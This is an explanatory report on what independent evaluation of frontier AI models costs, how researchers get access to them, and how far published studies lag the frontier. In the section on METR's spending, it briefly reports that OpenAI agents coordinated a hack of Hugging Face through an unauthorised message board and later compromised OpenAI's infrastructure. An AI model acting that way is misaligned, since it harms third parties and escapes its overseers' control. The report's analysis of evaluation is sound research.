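# Affordable access to frontier AI models for independent evaluators, and what researcher access to social platforms teaches about it

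## What independent evaluators need and who controls it

Independent evaluators of frontier AI test the most capable general-purpose AI models and work outside the companies that build them. The frontier moves as new models appear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind that of the best existing model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most of these models on computers they control and sell access to the models. An outsider who wants to test one needs the company's permission, usually has to pay, and can lose access if the company objects to the test.

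Social media researchers have faced a similar problem for longer. Platforms hold the records these researchers need, and over the years they have opened, narrowed and closed access to them. That history is one of the few precedents for deciding how outsiders should access AI models.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an evaluation as a set of tasks that someone presents to a model. NAAIMES is a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and safety evaluations measure how readily it causes or contributes to harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that safety claims depend heavily on the choice of tasks, because when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody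 built.

### An agent test, step by step

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, runs one of the best-known tests of AI agents. An agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. METR reports the result as a "time horizon". *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by the newsletter writer foxphilip, breaks the calculation into three steps. Researchers first record how long human experts take to do each task, from a few seconds to several hours or more. They then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that human time. Finally, they find the time horizon, which is the human task length at which the chance of success crosses a chosen level, such as 50%.

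METR fits a curve of roughly the form $p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^{\beta})$, where $t$ is the time a task takes a human and $p$ is the chance that the model completes it. $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% horizon, the value of $t$ at which $p$ is one half.

Each data point behind the curve comes from a rollout, one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. The software around the model, called a scaffold, sends the model a description of the fault. The model replies with a command, and the scaffold runs it on an isolated machine and sends back the result. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. A scoring program then checks whether the repair works.

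The messages travel through an API, which lets a program send requests to a company's model or database. The company bills by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. Since the model keeps no memory between requests, a simple scaffold resends the whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 100-step rollout sends about five million tokens, though developers often discount text they have already processed.

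One rollout per task is rarely enough, because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. With $n$ independent rollouts and a true success rate $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 25 percentage points with four rollouts and five with a hundred.

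Much of the model use also goes into work that never appears in the published score. Models do worse with badly chosen prompts and settings, so NAAIMES suggests that evaluators start by using 70–80% of the test items for tuning and keep 20–30% for the final result. Higher settings for "reasoning effort", which is how much the model works through a problem before answering, generally raise scores and cost more. An evaluator who economises on any of this risks measuring weaker performance than a well-funded user could get, and underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. NAAIMES expects that outside evaluators "will often be resource constrained" and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

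Evaluations take more work as AI models improve. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, and stronger models need longer ones. Longer tasks generally require longer rollouts.

### Why results from outside the developer matter

Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer's internal testing falls short because its staff cannot foresee every risk of the system they build, and because the company that judges whether a model is safe enough to release also profits from releasing it. Outside testing appears to help. Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that, after release, outside researchers found weaknesses involving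 languages with little training data and ways to remove safeguards through developers' own customisation services.

These cases show that outsiders find faults, but not how often they succeed, because nobody can count the faults that insiders and outsiders both missed. Hardly anyone disputes the principle of outside assessment, though there is disagreement about the terms. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise.

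An evaluation is strictly independent only if people outside the developer choose the questions and methods and can publish the results without the developer's consent. Some of the best-informed outside work does not meet this standard. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had been made, but readers could not check most of the grounds for those conclusions.

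### What access consists of

For many evaluators, access means having an API account and credits, which are a prepaid or donated allowance of model use. Anyone who has the account's key can spend the credits. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys and used up a substantial amount of its credits.

Evaluators' accounts can give different levels of access to a model. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also includes its internal workings, such as the numbers passing through the network while it computes an answer, and the ability to train the model further. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places "grey-box" access between the two. One example is access to log-probabilities, which express the probability the model assigns to each possible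 next token.

Deeper access can make some questions cheaper to answer. Suppose a model would produce a particular forbidden sentence once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator with black-box access would need about 10,000 queries to see it once, but one with the log-probabilities for that sentence can calculate its probability in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that the nonprofit Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest category in their classification is more than 20 working days, which gives evaluators time to design new tests and fix those that break.

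Besides varying the depth of access, developers increasingly use tiered access, which gives different classes of user different capabilities or safeguard settings. Brundage and colleagues point out that if a developer gives only certain customers a version with fewer guardrails, tests of the public product reveal little about that version. Conversely, a version that never refuses lets an evaluator measure how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, but the result does not describe what ordinary users encounter. A full assessment needs both the public version and the one that never refuses, and the developer decides who gets the latter.

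### Who the evaluators are

University researchers typically use ordinary black-box accounts, which they pay for with grants or credits donated by a developer. Some developers run researcher access programmes that give selected applicants free, cheaper or deeper access. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved the odds of admission to its programmes. They base this on informal conversations in 2024, which are weak evidence of actual favouritism, but a programme that doesn't explain its rejections can do little to dispel the impression.

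A few specialist nonprofits get much more access by private agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". This makes the team's members embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. But *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many such organisations grew on money from the effective altruism movement and share personnel with one another and with the AI industry.

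Government institutes have public budgets and, in some cases, access to models before release. The main examples are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They also shape how others test. CAISI, for example, introduced a draft guide in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and sought public comment on it.

Commercial firms test models under contract, and Anthropic lists the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that says embedded organisations should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Firms that sell a range of services to the AI industry will find this condition hard to meet.

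Journalists usually have the least: a consumer account, and perhaps a modest API budget. They do at least test the product their readers use.

An evaluator can belong to one of these groups and still control only part of an evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record does not show it running any model. The paper distinguishes control over a test's design from control over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access. Across twelve African evaluation projects and three international exercises, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure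 were never more than partly independent.

Part of that finding nearly follows from the definitions, because the framework counts the ability to keep testing without a provider's approval as part of independence. Its classification of funding is more open to dispute. Adan and colleagues treat a developer's credits as giving only partial control, since the developer can withdraw them, and treat philanthropic grants as the evaluator's own while they last. Bak-Coleman objects that grants bring ties of their own. Both can be right, because a foundation can decide which organisations exist to run tests even though it cannot switch off a model in the middle of one.

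### Why social media platforms are the comparison

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues warned that AI companies could follow the example of social platforms, which had used their terms of service to control access to material that users had posted publicly. Researchers studying those platforms had reported suspended accounts, cease-and-desist letters and a general fear of being sued. In both industries, a private company controls what outsiders need to study it and has commercial reasons to dislike some of the findings.

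Platforms and AI developers control different things, though. Platform data are records of what people wrote, saw and did. Releasing them can expose those people, most of whom never agreed to take part in a study, so privacy is a legitimate reason to refuse access, as well as a convenient one. But a dataset is easy to copy, and a researcher who has lawfully kept a copy can go on analysing it after the platform ends access.

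A model has no such stock of records. Evaluators create the data by querying the model, and every query uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. Saved answers remain useful after a developer retires a model, but nobody can ask it new questions. The risks of access also differ. A malicious tester could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can let an outsider work out details of a model's size and architecture. A competitor can also collect a model's answers and train a cheaper imitation on them.

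AI models differ from social platforms in two further ways that favour developers. Many social media posts are public, so researchers can roughly check the data a platform supplies. Longpre and colleagues observe that prominent AI models require an account and that their outputs are not public. This lets the developer see who is asking and prevents outsiders from seeing what the model tells other users. To learn how people use chatbots, researchers would need records of real conversations, which raise the same privacy problem as social media data.

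### Four questions about any access arrangement

Anyone who opens a platform or a model to outside researchers has to decide who vets the applicants, who pays, what legal protection the researchers get, whether the access will last, and whether it will match what the public uses.

Vetting determines who gets access by checking applicants' identity, affiliation, purpose and security. AI developers generally do it themselves, so they can favour friendly evaluators without refusing anyone outright. For large platforms in the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives the decision to a national regulator, which grants successful applicants the status of "vetted researcher".

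Payment can come from the evaluator, a foundation, a government or the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum letter rules out any payment that depends on the findings, and Anthropic says evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess. These rules address obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer can still donate credits unconditionally and then decline to renew them. Evaluators who need more credits know this, and may feel pressure to please the developer.

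Longpre and colleagues read the leading AI companies' terms of service in 2024 as prohibiting research into most of the sensitive flaws that safety researchers look for. They proposed a safe harbour, a promise or rule that good-faith research within stated limits will not lead to a lawsuit or a suspended account.

Lasting access matters because nobody can repeat a test on a model that has changed or disappeared. It is harder to judge from outside whether the model being served is faithful to the original. NAAIMES warns that a provider may serve a model degraded by compression or a faulty configuration, and that overall scores may not reveal the problem. It advises evaluators to run a few items first and compare the results with published scores, including the developer's own. This check will catch accidental degradation, but it is weaker when the developer's published scores are themselves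 in question. Researchers who received datasets from social platforms faced the same difficulty, because the company that supplied the data also held the only complete original.

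## Spending records: what an evaluation costs

Companies charge for API use by the amount used, so every evaluation has a recorded cost, and a few organisations have published theirs. These records are the most direct evidence of whether outsiders can afford to test frontier models, but they necessarily omit studies that evaluators could not afford to run.

### The cost formula

The cost of a test that runs through an API is roughly

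$$C = M \times T \times k \times (n_{in}\,p_{in} + n_{out}\,p_{out}) + G + H + S$$

The number of rollouts is $M \times T \times k$, where $M$ is the number of models, $T$ the number of tasks and $k$ the number of attempts each model makes at each task. In an average rollout, the scaffold sends the model $n_{in}$ tokens and the model writes $n_{out}$ tokens, including the text it produces while working on the task. Developers charge separate prices for input ($p_{in}$) and output ($p_{out}$), and output usually costs several times as much. The remaining terms cover grading ($G$), computing hardware ($H$) and staff ($S$).

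A team that doubles its models, tasks and repeats pays eight times as much for model use, because these numbers multiply. Comparing two scaffolds doubles that cost again. Grading also grows with the number of rollouts, since each one has to be scored.

### A worked example

In the 100-step repair task from the previous section, the scaffold resends the whole history at each step, so it sends about five million tokens in total. Suppose the model also writes 30,000 tokens. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, gives prices for two models that differed widely in cost. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while Google's budget model Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. Newer models have since overtaken both, so these prices are out of date, but the method is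 the same at any price.

One rollout on Claude Opus 4.1 costs $5 \times 15 + 0.03 \times 75 = 77.25$ dollars. On Gemini 2.0 Flash it costs $5 \times 0.10 + 0.03 \times 0.40$, or about 51 cents. Opus 4.1 therefore costs about 150 times as much. About 97% of the Opus 4.1 cost is for input, nearly all of it text that the model has already processed.

A benchmark of 50 such tasks then costs the following, if the true success rate on every task is 50%:

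| Attempts per task | Rollouts | Standard error (percentage points) | Cost on Claude Opus 4.1 | Cost on Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7.1 | $3,863 | $26 |
| 4 | 200 | 3.5 | $15,450 | $102 |
| 16 | 800 | 1.8 | $61,800 | $410 |

Each row has half the error of the row above and costs four times as much, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts.

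Even this is optimistic, because real tasks differ in difficulty. If the 50 tasks are a sample from some wider class of work, and $p_i$ is the model's true success rate on task $i$, the error is closer to

$$SE^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{T} + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{T\,k}$$

Repeats shrink only the second term. If a model always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, that term is zero, and the standard error stays at 7.1 points however many times the evaluator repeats the test. Reducing it would require writing new tasks.

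Evaluators could save money by testing the cheaper model that many developers sell alongside their top one, but the results would describe only the cheaper model. A finding that it cannot carry out a cyberattack gives little reassurance about the top model. A smaller problem is that the savings may be less than the price suggests. At a fifth of the price per token, the evaluation would cost a fifth as much if the cheaper model used the same number of tokens, but a weaker model may use more if it takes more steps or makes more false starts.

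### What testers have paid

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs agents through standard tests and records the cost of each run, provides one of the most detailed public accounts of evaluation spending. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts, covering nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The average was $1.84 per rollout, but a single pass through a whole benchmark cost anywhere from 12 cents to $2,829. A separate reproduction by a researcher named Ndzomga cost a similar amount in total, $46,000 for 242 agent runs.

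The $40,000 paid for a single pass through each benchmark. Eight passes would cost about $320,000 and cut the random error by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. They would also show how consistent the agents are, which a single pass cannot. In older results on τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service requests, the success rate fell from 60% on one attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts. If every task had carried the same 60% chance, the rate for all eight would have been $0.6^8$, or under 2%, so the agents must have been solving some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. This matters for safety work because an agent that reliably completes a few harmful tasks poses a different problem from one that occasionally completes any of them. HAL has paused its testing of new models to work on reliability.

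The $2,829 run was on GAIA, a test of general assistant work. Paying more did not reliably produce a higher score. OpenAI's o3 model scored 28.5% at about that price, while a different agent scored 57.6% for $1,686. On Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, and another cost $171 and scored 42%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these scores don't show what agents can do now. The cost differences are still instructive because the HAL team found the same pattern across many pairs of agents.

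Much of the difference comes from the scaffold. A project called Exgentic spent $22,000 running different agent configurations on identical tasks and found a 33-fold spread in cost, which *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* attributes chiefly to the choice of scaffold. A scaffold can raise the cost by resending every web page the agent has visited instead of a short summary, or by allowing thirty retries instead of three. An outside evaluator who finds an efficient scaffold may therefore save more than any discount would. The developer has usually done this tuning already, but an outside evaluator needs trial runs to do it, and these cost money that published totals often leave out.

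Paying 33 times the minimum price may be justified. If the cheap scaffold gives up early on hard tasks, it will look efficient on average but miss cases where the model can succeed at something dangerous. A spending record shows what someone paid for one configuration on one date, so it cannot establish the minimum cost of a sound test.

### Grading, hardware and staff

For simple tests, grading is almost free because a program compares the answer with a key. For open-ended work, grading can cost more than the test itself. OpenAI's PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and grades the results against 8,316 separate criteria. With OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, the agent used about $400 of API calls per paper, or $8,000 in all. A smaller model, o3-mini, graded the results for $66 per paper, which added $1,320. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830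 per paper, or $16,600 in all, twice as much as the agent's own work. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts one evaluation at about $9,500, including o3-mini's grading and some hardware. Comparing six models with three attempts each would therefore cost about $170,000, even with o3-mini as the grader.

OpenAI also made a version of PaperBench for groups that could not afford the full one. It skips running the agent's code, which halves the cost of the rollouts and cuts grading to $10 per paper, for a total of about $4,200. But this version does not check whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

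Hardware accounts for a large share of the cost when the agent has to train models as part of the task. In MLE-Bench, also from OpenAI, the agent enters 75 past data-science competitions and gets 24 hours on a graphics processor for each. Those 1,800 processor-hours cost about $2,700, roughly half of the $5,500 total for one pass with o1-preview. API credits do not cover hardware, so an evaluator who receives only donated credits still needs money or machines from elsewhere.

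Staff costs are the hardest to find in published records. One pass through METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, needs $140 to $840 of hardware. But METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours, as a baseline for the agents. The Decoder reports that METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled research work in a separate study. At that rate, 71 full-length attempts would cost about $85,000, roughly a hundred times the hardware cost of the most expensive pass. Evaluators can reuse such a baseline for many models, but only until the tasks become too easy for new models.

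At the same rate, a researcher who spends 500 hours designing tests, fixing scaffolds and reading transcripts costs $75,000, so the $9,500 API bill for PaperBench is not the main expense of a small study. The bill can still be a problem for a university group. Its researchers' salaries often come from existing grants or teaching posts, but *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that universities do not usually budget for evaluation as a form of research computing. A doctoral student may have three years to work on a question but be unable to pay for a $2,829 run.

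### What METR spends

METR works on a much larger scale than most academic groups, and the theft of its API key gives some idea of how heavily it uses models. METR (2026) reports that the thieves used credits worth about $600,000 at normal prices over three weeks, fifteen times what HAL spent on 21,730 rollouts. METR did not notice sooner partly because its own normal use was so heavy. It lost no cash because the developer had donated the credits.

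An incident investigation costs more than a benchmark run because it has no fixed list of tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face over several days through an unauthorised shared message board. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises investigating why the agents behaved as they did. They focused on one week of activity and left out several related matters, including earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

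In October 2026 METR published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that developers lose control of their most advanced AI systems. The proposal reportedly puts the investigation's API credits at about $400,000 and estimates that a rigorous two-month study would cost more than $10 million. At the investigation's daily rate, two months would use at most about $4 million of credits, so the higher estimate implies more extensive experiments, a larger staff, or both. The estimate is plausible, because finding the cause of an agent's behaviour can mean recreating the situation many times and changing one detail each time. However, it is a forecast by an organisation that might carry out such a study, and it values tokens at the price customers pay, which may be well above the developer's cost of producing them.

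In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, so one $10 million study would use up two years of funding for one of them. By August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR could probably pay for such a study if it gave up something else, but very few other independent evaluators could.

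### The price of secret test material

Cybersecurity tests have an expense that the formula includes in staff costs but doesn't show separately. In July 2026, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that AI models' hacking skills were outgrowing the existing tests, so evaluators need harder ones. One way to test whether a model can find a serious weakness in real software is to use an unpublished flaw, because the model may remember a published one from its training data or look it up.

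Evaluators have to compete for undisclosed software flaws with software makers, who pay rewards to people who report them, and with brokers and governments, who buy them for use in attacks. Once the software maker repairs a flaw and publishes the details, later models can learn about it, and the evaluator needs another. Keeping the flaw secret to preserve the test would leave everyone who uses the software exposed. Evaluators can instead plant flaws in software written for the purpose. This avoids that competition, but it takes expert time and may produce flaws unlike those that occur naturally.

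### Why prices fall while bills rise

Claims about the price of AI seem to conflict. Epoch AI, a research institute, looked at six benchmarks over three years and found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Yet Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that soaring computing costs and shrinking testing periods are putting pressure on the people who test frontier models.

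Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found both trends in the same data. The four researchers, all at MIT, took records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied them by the lowest price on offer at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t + \varepsilon$$

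where price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, $t$ is time and the logit stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. The coefficient $\beta_2$ captures how the price changes from year to year for models with the same score. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest and best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

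Suppose that running the best model on some benchmark costs $1,000 today. In a year, matching its score should cost $100 to $200, while running the best model then should cost $3,000 to $18,000. The newer model scores higher, but it costs more because it is larger or writes far more text to reach an answer. Newer models' tendency to use more tokens also explains part of the gap between Epoch AI's figure and the one from Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. Epoch AI measured the price per token, whereas Gundlach and colleagues also counted the tokens used.

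METR (2026) pictures the two trends with a curve for each model, with spending on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical. The curve shows the least spending needed to reach a given score, and the score the model gets at a given high level of spending. A new model may reach the old score with less spending and also keep improving at levels where the old model had stopped. In that case, it costs less to reproduce the old result but more to find the new model's maximum score.

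The MIT estimates are imprecise. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 prices from 19 models. The rates also depend on the level of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. None of these benchmarks is a long agent test like those METR runs, and for those tests it is disputed whether costs are rising or falling. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the cost of the peak performance METR measures may well have been growing exponentially. But METR's time horizons appear to lengthen almost as fast when each agent's spending is limited to a small fraction of what a human would cost. If that holds up, rising ability on such tasks does not depend on rising spending, though measuring the most an agent can do may still be expensive.

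### Which trend matters to a safety evaluator

For most commercial users, the falling price matters more, because each year a cheaper model can do the job they need done. Safety evaluators usually want to know the worst that the newest model could do, so the rising cost limits them.

A small budget can make a model look safer than it is. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR staff member joelbkr, argues that many published scores would rise substantially if agents could use tokens until their performance levelled off. METR does not yet know where that happens. More tokens seem to help with large projects that split into parts and with experiments that reward trying many cheap options, but may not help with other tasks. The UK AI Security Institute has run agents for millions of steps to study the effect. An evaluator who has to stop after a hundred steps can report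 that the model did at least this well, but not how much better it would have done with more steps.

An evaluator needs to spend only as much as those whose misuse the test is meant to anticipate. If the concern is a lone criminal with $5,000, a result at $5,000 per attempt is enough. If it is a government, or a developer's own agents running inside the company at enormous scale, an outside evaluator is unlikely to match the budget and has to extrapolate from smaller runs.

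It is reasonable to tell an evaluator to wait for prices to fall if the research is about methods, such as whether a new scoring procedure agrees with human judges. Studies of how widely a known ability has spread can also wait, because the falling price is itself the finding. Once a cheap model can do what only an expensive one could do a year earlier, many more people can misuse it. Teaching and the replication of older results can often wait too.

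Waiting for prices to fall does not work when an evaluation is meant to affect a decision about releasing a model, or to warn people who are already using it. An evaluator would have to wait about a year for a 5- to 10-fold saving, and Brundage and colleagues stop counting a model as frontier once it is more than a year behind the best. A given level of ability gets cheaper usually because a different model now provides it. The original model's price may not fall, and its developer may retire it. A cheaper model with the same score on science questions can have quite different safeguards and a different tendency to deceive its users, so testing it later cannot replace testing the original.

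### Asking fewer questions

Evaluations were already expensive before agents. In 2022, Stanford researchers released HELM, a broad test of language models. Running it on 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in API use and computing. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, Perlitz and colleagues later showed that 100 to 200 times less computing gave nearly the same ranking of the models. They proposed testing every model with little computing at first, then using more to separate the best ones.

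Other researchers chose the questions more carefully. The tinyBenchmarks project cut a 14,000-question test of general knowledge, MMLU, to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common version, the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

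where $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers estimate both numbers from the answers of earlier models. A new model then has to answer only a small, informative set, and the formula predicts the rest.

The theory also shows which questions are worth keeping. For a given sharpness, the information a question provides is proportional to $P_i(1-P_i)$, which is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. A question it answers correctly 90% of the time provides about a third as much. Ndzomga applied a similar idea to agents by keeping only tasks that earlier agents had passed 30–70% of the time, which made the tests 2 to 3.5 times cheaper and preserved the ranking. The saving is much smaller than for static tests because an agent benchmark may have only 50 or 100 tasks, each rollout is long, and its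 result depends partly on luck. No general method of this kind exists for benchmarks in which the agent trains models.

The methods behind these savings are poorly suited to safety evaluation because they all aim to preserve the ranking of models, which is rarely the purpose of a safety test. Two models can keep their order while both cross a dangerous threshold. Ndzomga's filter also discards the tasks that almost no earlier agent could do, which are where a dangerous new ability would first show up. An evaluator could add the hardest tasks back, but would then lose part of the saving.

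Rare behaviour costs even more to measure. If an evaluator runs $n$ independent rollouts and sees no harmful act, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean rollouts, which would cost $55,000 at HAL's average of $1.84 each, or $2.3 million at the $77.25 in the worked example. Evaluators can find the behaviour sooner by looking for situations that provoke it, but this only shows how the model acts in those situations, so they have to estimate separately how often the situations arise.

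### Paying less for the same tokens

Discounts are the least controversial saving because they leave the test unchanged. With caching, the developer charges less for text it has recently processed. Suppose the discounted price is a tenth of the normal one. In the worked example, only about 100,000 of the five million input tokens are new. On Claude Opus 4.1, the new tokens would cost $1.50, the repeated text $7.35 and the output $2.25, so the rollout would cost $11.10 instead of $77.25. A scaffold gets this discount only if it resends the history unaltered, so one that keeps rewriting or trimming the early part loses it, though it may save money by sending less text.

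Many developers also sell batch processing, a cheaper service for requests that can wait. It works well for tests made of thousands of separate questions but poorly for agents, because each of an agent's requests depends on the reply to the one before. If every batch took an hour, a 100-step rollout would take more than four days. Charnock and colleagues reported that outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, so such a team would hardly have time for a second attempt.

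### Sharing results

A more basic way to save money is to avoid paying for the same rollout twice. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark because the first to do so published only a final score. If the first team had released its logs, which record each rollout in full along with its settings, the others could have spent their money on new questions. The EvalEval Coalition's project Every Eval Ever provides a common format for such records and converters for several popular testing tools. METR (2026) reports that it released Hawk, its platform for large-scale evaluations, for anyone to use, which saves other groups engineering time but doesn't reduce the number of tokens they need.

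The Hugging Face article argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shortening tests combined. Its own figures do not support this for agent benchmarks, because using a result twice halves the cost per use, while Ndzomga's filter saves between 50% and 71%. The claim is more convincing for benchmarks like MLE-Bench, where nobody has found a general way to shorten the test.

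Shared logs also improve existing results. The HAL team read its own logs and found that one scaffold for τ-bench had leaked test data to the agents, so it withdrew the scaffold in December 2025. The team also noted that an agent that did nothing would have passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench. A reader who saw only the final scores would have been unlikely to notice either fault.

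But a log records how one version of a model behaved in one scaffold on one date. Existing logs don't show how a model released last week behaves, so sharing them helps least with new models, where costs are rising fastest. Publishing logs can also spoil a test, because developers may train later models on the tasks and solutions in them. Some logs from cyber or biological tests would be too dangerous to publish. Evaluators could share those privately, but somebody would have to decide who may see them. And anyone who saves money by relying on a developer's logs is trusting the developer to have run the test properly and released all the results.

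## Published research: who tests which models

Few evaluators publish what they spent, but their papers normally name the models they tested. Thousands of these papers together can show whether researchers outside the AI companies are testing current frontier models. They give little direct evidence of why researchers chose those models, so any claim that price influenced the choice needs a separate argument.

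Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers about language models dated between January 2022 and the start of April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. They sorted these into medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and a category for the rest. The results therefore describe general academic research better than the work of specialist safety evaluators such as METR.

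### How far behind the frontier

The audit measures distance on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one capability score per model. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and places other models relative to those two. For a paper whose authors tested the set of models $M$ on date $t$, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \max_{j\ \text{available at}\ t} ECI(j) \;-\; \max_{j \in M} ECI(j)$$

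The gap is the difference in score between the best model a paper tests and the best model available. Using only the best model from a paper that tests several keeps the gap small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, so a paper that tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model available would have a gap of 7.9 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor could compute a gap for 12,668 papers. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is about 1.3 times the distance between those two Claude models and less than the 12.63 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. About 17% of the papers included a test of the best model available.

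The gap between the frontier and the models in published papers grew by 4.07 points a year. Over roughly the same period, the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, which implies that the models in published papers improved by about 8.4 points a year, or two-thirds as fast. At the frontier's pace, a gap of 10.45 points is ten months of progress. Under Brundage and colleagues' one-year definition, the median paper's model would still just have counted as frontier when researchers tested it, but probably not by publication.

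A gap of ten points doesn't mean a paper's conclusion is wrong. Nobody has rerun these studies on newer models, and the index can't be converted into a success rate on any particular medical or legal task.

### How firm the numbers are

The evidence that the gap is growing is stronger than the evidence for its size, because the size depends on two assumptions. One is the date of testing, which only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text state. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. The median gap is 14.84 points if they assume no delay between testing and publication, and 3.83 points if they assume a full year.

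Among the 746 papers that state their test date and name a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Perhaps most researchers test their models much more than six months before publication, in which case the 180-day rule exaggerates the gap. Or researchers careful enough to record a date may also be more likely to use a recent model. Applying the 180-day rule to those 746 papers as if their dates were unknown could show which explanation is right. A median near 10 would suggest that the rule exaggerates the gap, and one near 3.5 would suggest that researchers who record dates use newer models.

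The audit's other assumption is that papers that name the model only as "ChatGPT" used GPT-3.5 Turbo, although ChatGPT has run on many different models. This affects 1,897 of the 12,668 papers. In the 189 cases where the full text did name the model, the assumption had overstated the gap 119 times and never understated it. Dropping every paper that mentions an unspecified ChatGPT lowers the median to 7.49. Assuming instead that researchers always had the best model ChatGPT offered at the time lowers it to 2.21, though probably few of them did.

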